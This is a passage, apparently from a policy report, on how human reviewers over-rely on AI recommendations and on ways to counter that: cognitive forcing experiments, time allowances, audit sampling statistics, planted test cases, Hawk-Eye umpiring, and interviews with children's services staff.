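Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such techniques in an online experiment with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI tool gave advice that was right three times in four. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once. The forcing techniques required participants to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.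 Its second row is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | No tool | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Advice right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the advice was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people with no tool still did much better. Across all cases, forcing barely changed that share, apparently because participants also rejected more good advice.

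On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the tool is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the tool is right, so it improves overall accuracy if the tool is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. At the 40% error rate assumed earlier for mixed-evidence cases, accuracy would rise from 46% to 51%. At a 10% error rate, it would fall from 66% to 63%. The threshold is very rough because the 5-point loss could be chance, but these estimates are a reason to try forcing on mixed-evidence cases and not on clear ones.

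The three techniques did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording a first view over waiting 30 seconds. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy mental effort gained more from them. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and the best substitute, their success rate when the advice was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%.

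*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in a field closer to triage, assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in participants' decisions.

A reviewer short of time can also get round the procedure by entering a quick guess and then accepting the recommendation. With a summary tool, the equivalent procedure would be to note the main facts from the transcript before opening the summary, which could easily use up the 23 minutes that the Home Office's tool saves. Still, recording a first view lets an auditor see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the tool's answer.

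### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. Asking them to explain acceptances too would remove that imbalance, but it would take a lot of time. In the earlier example, a caseworker without a volume target accepted 80 of 100 recommendations. At six minutes each, explaining those acceptances would take eight hours.

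Versions that take less time do little to even out the effort of accepting and rejecting. If the software required reasons for a random one in five acceptances, the caseworker would spend 96 minutes giving them. That averages 1.2 minutes per acceptance, compared with six per rejection. A one-minute note on every acceptance would take 80 minutes in total and leave a gap of five minutes.

The wording of the question probably matters more. A reviewer can answer "Why do you agree?" by copying the tool's reasoning, but would find it harder to name the strongest evidence against the recommendation without opening the file.

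Some indirect evidence supports using a question of this kind. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI tool's plan for a writing task, then its draft. Before seeing the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add to mental load. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so asking staff which prompt they prefer may be a poor way to choose one.

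Reviewing a writing plan is very different from deciding an asylum claim, and these participants did not answer the same question 30 times a day for a year. Reviewers who do may learn a stock sentence that the software accepts. Wang and Baiocchi's staggered design could be used to measure how quickly that happens.

### Showing what the tool did not consider

A screen could show the reviewer which evidence the tool left out, for example that a forecast does not use nursing notes or anything that happened after admission. This would address the mistaken belief that the tool has already taken everything into account. naviHealth encouraged that belief by instructing coordinators, in a training document, to reply that the forecast already allowed for severity.

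The Colorado hotline teams all knew what their score left out, so the trial cannot show how much that knowledge helped.

Giving people more information about a recommendation can make them more willing to accept it, whether or not it is correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI tool that used more than one type of input and was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice based on each type of input, an explanation, or both. Participants who saw both followed correct advice in 77.4% of cases, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. But they also rejected wrong advice less often, in 35.4% of cases compared with 43.8%.

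The fuller display made people trust the tool more but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Appropriate reliance still rose from 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, because the tool's advice was correct three times as often as it was wrong. If the tool had been right in fewer than about 47% of cases, the same change in behaviour would have made decisions worse. The display showed what the tool had used, but a list of what it had missed might have a different effect.

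Explanations seem to help most when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments that fit this pattern, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. The researchers expected people to think harder when shown only part of an explanation. Partial explanations did reduce reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

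An asylum summary is harder for a caseworker to check than a spelling correction. Linking each statement in the summary to its source passage would help the caseworker find errors but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no link.

### Leaving room for "not enough evidence"

When evidence is thin, the right response may be to say that nobody can decide yet. A tool that always gives an answer makes people less likely to say so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI tool nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer any of them.

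In the first experiment, people without the tool declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, access to the tool raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In one experiment, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The incentive raised the share of questions that participants with the tool declined to answer from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people with the same incentive and no tool. It also led participants with the tool to ask for advice less often and get more answers right. Results were similar when the advice appeared without being requested.

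The study used film trivia, which involves no case file and doesn't affect anyone's future, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional reviewers. But the participants already had a way to decline and rarely used it, which suggests that adding an "insufficient evidence" button would not be enough. An organisation could instead ask reviewers whether the file is complete before showing them the recommendation, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not test that order.

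A volume target discourages reviewers from asking for more evidence, since a file that needs another document does not count as closed. The organisation could give reviewers credit for justified requests and exclude the time spent waiting for a reply. Reviewers might then use requests to put off awkward files, so someone would have to monitor how many are pending and for how long. Requests also lengthen the wait for the person who needs the decision.

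### Advice under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI tool's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

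The tool helped on average. It cut the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown, so it offset the accuracy lost to time pressure.

The results were worse when experts judged whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, a threshold for some DNA tests. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert switched from a right answer to the tool's wrong one. In 29, the tool's advice corrected a mistake. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the tool, because people estimating the same image twice often give different answers, and nobody repeated the task without the tool. The 7% is a share of all assessments, but the tool could mislead an expert only where it was wrong and the expert had been right, so the rate in those cases must be higher.

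The harmful changes occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without time pressure. But time pressure made the experts rely more on the tool. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The harmful changes ended further from the truth under time pressure, by 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but with only 19 cases in each group this difference could easily be chance.

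Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. A countdown gives everyone the same ten seconds per image, whereas a reviewer under a daily quota can choose which files to rush. The example with 32 cases showed why the rushed files are likely to be the difficult ones.

Recording a first view is also harder to fit in under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people in a hurry were significantly faster, and about as accurate, when they saw the advice before deciding than when they had to decide first. Over-reliance among those who decided first rose marginally under pressure. An organisation that adds this step without adding time may therefore slow decisions without improving them.

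More time does not always help, however. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites a study in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI tool's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes thought for longer but tended to rely more on wrong advice. Extra time may do little if reviewers have nothing more to look at. It should help more when they have an unread transcript and use the time to read it, because they can find facts that the tool missed.

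### Time allowances, team targets and agreement rates

An organisation can give difficult cases their own time allowance. In the 32-case example, clear cases take 10 minutes and cases with mixed evidence take 45. If the organisation credits a reviewer with those times, 19 clear cases and six mixed ones add up to 460 minutes, close to a full day. The reviewer no longer has to skip a file to meet the target, but the organisation needs 25% more staff time to get through the same queue (600 minutes instead of 480).

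Credits give reviewers a new reason to accept mixed-evidence cases unread, because doing so earns 45 minutes of credit for five minutes' work. Reviewers might also label easy files as difficult. If the tool did the labelling instead, it would miss conflicts with evidence outside its data, such as a nurse's note that contradicts the forecast. It may be better for reviewers to request the longer allowance and for auditors to check a sample of requests.

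Setting the target for a team instead of a person reduces the effect of chance. If a quarter of cases are mixed and they arrive at random, a reviewer with 32 files gets eight mixed ones on average, but the number commonly varies by two or three. Each mixed case adds 35 minutes, so the day's work varies by about 86 minutes. Averaged over a team of nine, the variation falls to about 29 minutes a person. Colleagues can also take simple files from someone who has a hard one. However, if the target leaves each person two hours short of time, the team will be short of time too, and colleagues may put pressure on whoever reads most slowly.

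None of the trials described so far compared separate allowances with a single one, or team targets with individual ones. The arguments for separate allowances and team targets rely on this kind of arithmetic and on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An organisation could test both measures by introducing them in some teams before others and comparing the quality of decisions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides more evidence against scoring individuals by agreement rate. Its figures imply that the fuller display raised agreement with the tool from about 65% to 74%, but participants got no better at telling good advice from bad. Rewarding overrides would be no better. Across the experiment, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

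Monitoring how much people use a tool can also make them use it less. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Managers can still calculate the rate of reliance for a whole office to find faults in the tool.

### Auditing accepted recommendations

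Suppose auditors draw 200 accepted recommendations at random, decide each case again from its full file and find 20 errors, or 10%. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of 10%, from about 6% to 14%.

That would be enough to refute a manager's claim that errors are below 2%, but not to show whether a new target had raised the error rate. An organisation would need nearly 700 cases from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. Five errors in a reviewer's 50 audited files are weak grounds for a warning, because the plausible range for that reviewer's true error rate runs from about 2% to 18%.

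The range accounts only for random sampling error. If supervisors choose the 200 files because something looked odd, or staff pick files they are proud of, the true rate could be far outside it. A larger sample chosen the same way would narrow the range but not correct this bias.

Auditors can learn more by sampling difficult cases separately. Suppose a quarter of an organisation's cases have mixed evidence and the rest are clear. Auditors check 100 of each and find two errors in the clear cases and 28 in the mixed ones. The combined error rate in the sample, 15%, would overstate the organisation's overall rate, which is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 28% = 8.5% after weighting. The 28% error rate for mixed cases is more useful, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%.

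If re-deciding a file takes 45 minutes, 200 files take 150 hours, about a month of one person's work. Auditors should reach their own decision before they see the tool's recommendation or the first decision, because otherwise they may defer to the tool as well. Two auditors should independently decide some of the same files, since experienced people disagree about mixed evidence. Even then, an audit shows only whether the file supported the decision.

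### Planted test cases

A planted case is a file with a known answer and a deliberately wrong recommendation, which managers add to the ordinary queue to test whether reviewers notice errors. Ordinary files test this less efficiently, because most recommendations are right and nobody knows in advance which are wrong. The experiments with simulated tools used the same method, and Allegheny County's faulty scores tested reviewers in a similar way by accident.

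The queue also needs planted cases with correct recommendations. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect result.

Small samples again make the results imprecise. If one reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 81%. If 20 reviewers catch 240 of 400, the interval is about 55% to 65%, or somewhat wider if the reviewers differ a lot in skill. Planted cases are therefore better for testing an office and its procedures than for ranking its staff.

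Planted cases take time from real applicants, and mishandling one could do harm, for instance if someone acted on a fictional report to a child-abuse hotline. Closed cases with the names changed would be more realistic than invented ones, but managers would have to stop each one before it led to a letter or a visit. Staff should know that planted cases exist. This may make them more careful with every file, which would be welcome, but the test would then overstate how well they read when no cases are planted. The experiments above do not show whether planted cases improve decisions over time.

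### Tennis umpires under electronic review

Checking people's decisions can also change which mistakes they make. From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge line calls, and the Hawk-Eye camera system showed the stadium where the ball had landed. Almog and colleagues compared umpires' first calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 with it. The cameras recorded the ball in both sets of matches, so the researchers could count mistakes that nobody challenged.

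Umpires became more willing to call a close ball in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences for the umpire. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and a player may dispute that decision too. Within matches, umpires also shifted their later calls away from the type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and the shift was stronger after a wrong "out" call.

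The table gives unadjusted figures for every 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| First calls without review | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| First calls with review | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Left after successful challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Review clearly reduced the number of mistakes that stood. Umpires' overall accuracy on first calls did not change significantly after adjustment, so there was no sign that they became careless because a machine would correct them. But their calls did shift, and if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, that shift would make review less valuable than if they had called as before.

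Tournaments did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. Umpires also make their calls instantly and without a recommendation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what to expect in triage.

Audits can also distort judgement if they check only one kind of decision. If an asylum office checks only grants, a caseworker can avoid criticism by refusing doubtful claims. If it checks only cases where reviewers accepted the system's recommendation, they have a reason to reject more recommendations, including sound ones. An audit should therefore cover every kind of decision and report wrong grants and wrong refusals separately, because a fall in total errors could hide a rise in the more harmful kind.

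### What officials say about using tools

Interviews give a more hopeful picture of reviewers than many of the experiments do. For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Snow interviewed 13 children's services staff in Britain and the United States about three tools that flagged families, scored them or summarised their histories. Nine combined a tool's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing", five ignored the tool and one deferred to it, with some people counted in two categories. The person who deferred did so over a high-risk warning, perhaps out of caution about a child rather than trust in the software.

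Snow identified five conditions that were common among people who combined the two:

- They understood what data the tool used and what it predicted.
- They accepted that human judgement has limits.
- They thought the tool was useful.
- They had a chance to give feedback or change how it worked.
- Its results mostly matched their experience.

The first condition supports showing reviewers what information a tool does and does not use. Some staff ignored their tool because they believed it could not take account of written case notes, although both AI tools did. The fourth gives managers a reason to act on complaints. Two users of the same tool knew its data were out of date. One felt that nobody listened to her complaints and stopped using it. The other joined a pilot to improve the data and asked partner organisations for current information two weeks before discussing a child.

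These patterns come from a few conversations, and the conditions may not cause good use, since people who like a tool may take more trouble to understand it. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool and could only say what they expected to do. The others described their own behaviour, and such accounts can be wrong, as one Allegheny screener's was. Some staff had also been told in training not to rely on the tool alone.

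Combining a tool with judgement does not guarantee a good decision either. Seven of the nine showed signs of bias when Snow gave them hypothetical cases. Several would have treated a low-risk child more cautiously because a similar case had gone wrong the week before. Snow considers the fifth condition a poor reason to trust a tool, because it favours a tool that confirms what people already think. A reviewer who accepts a tool's result only when it agrees with their first view will get no help from it when that view is wrong.
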